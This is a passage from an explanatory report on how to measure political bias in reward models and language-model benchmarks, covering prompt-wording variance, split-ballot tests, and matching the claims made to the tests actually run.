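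One faulty version of a prompt can also distort the results. Messing wrote a fifth prompt for the MMLU test that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format, which the rules for acceptable versions didn't allow.

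If experts still disagree about whether two wordings of an important item mean the same thing, a split-ballot experiment can help. If people answer both wordings alike, a reward model that reverses its ranking between them is reacting to a difference that doesn't change people's answers. If people answer them differently, the researcher should treat the wordings as separate items.

Strict requirements might also prevent useful early work. Elle's study used limited computing power to draw attention to a neglected question, and Fulay and colleagues found a left-leaning pattern using only pairs of statements. A developer doesn't need proof to start investigating a reward model, because a false alarm wastes a few days of work, while a missed bias could reach every user of the policy. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, and suggest publishing the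 checklist with an explanation for each skipped item.

Researchers can still run narrow tests if they limit their claims to match. After testing one template, a researcher can report that the reward model scored "yes" above "no" on that text. Saying that the model favours higher taxes requires the same result under paraphrases, reversed questions, and changes to the order and wording of the answers. Saying that it leans left requires a balanced set of questions on many topics and more than one template. Saying that it agrees most with people on low incomes requires beating the flat and shuffled baselines as well. A prediction about what a policy will learn should rest on scores for full replies, preferably ones the policy would write.
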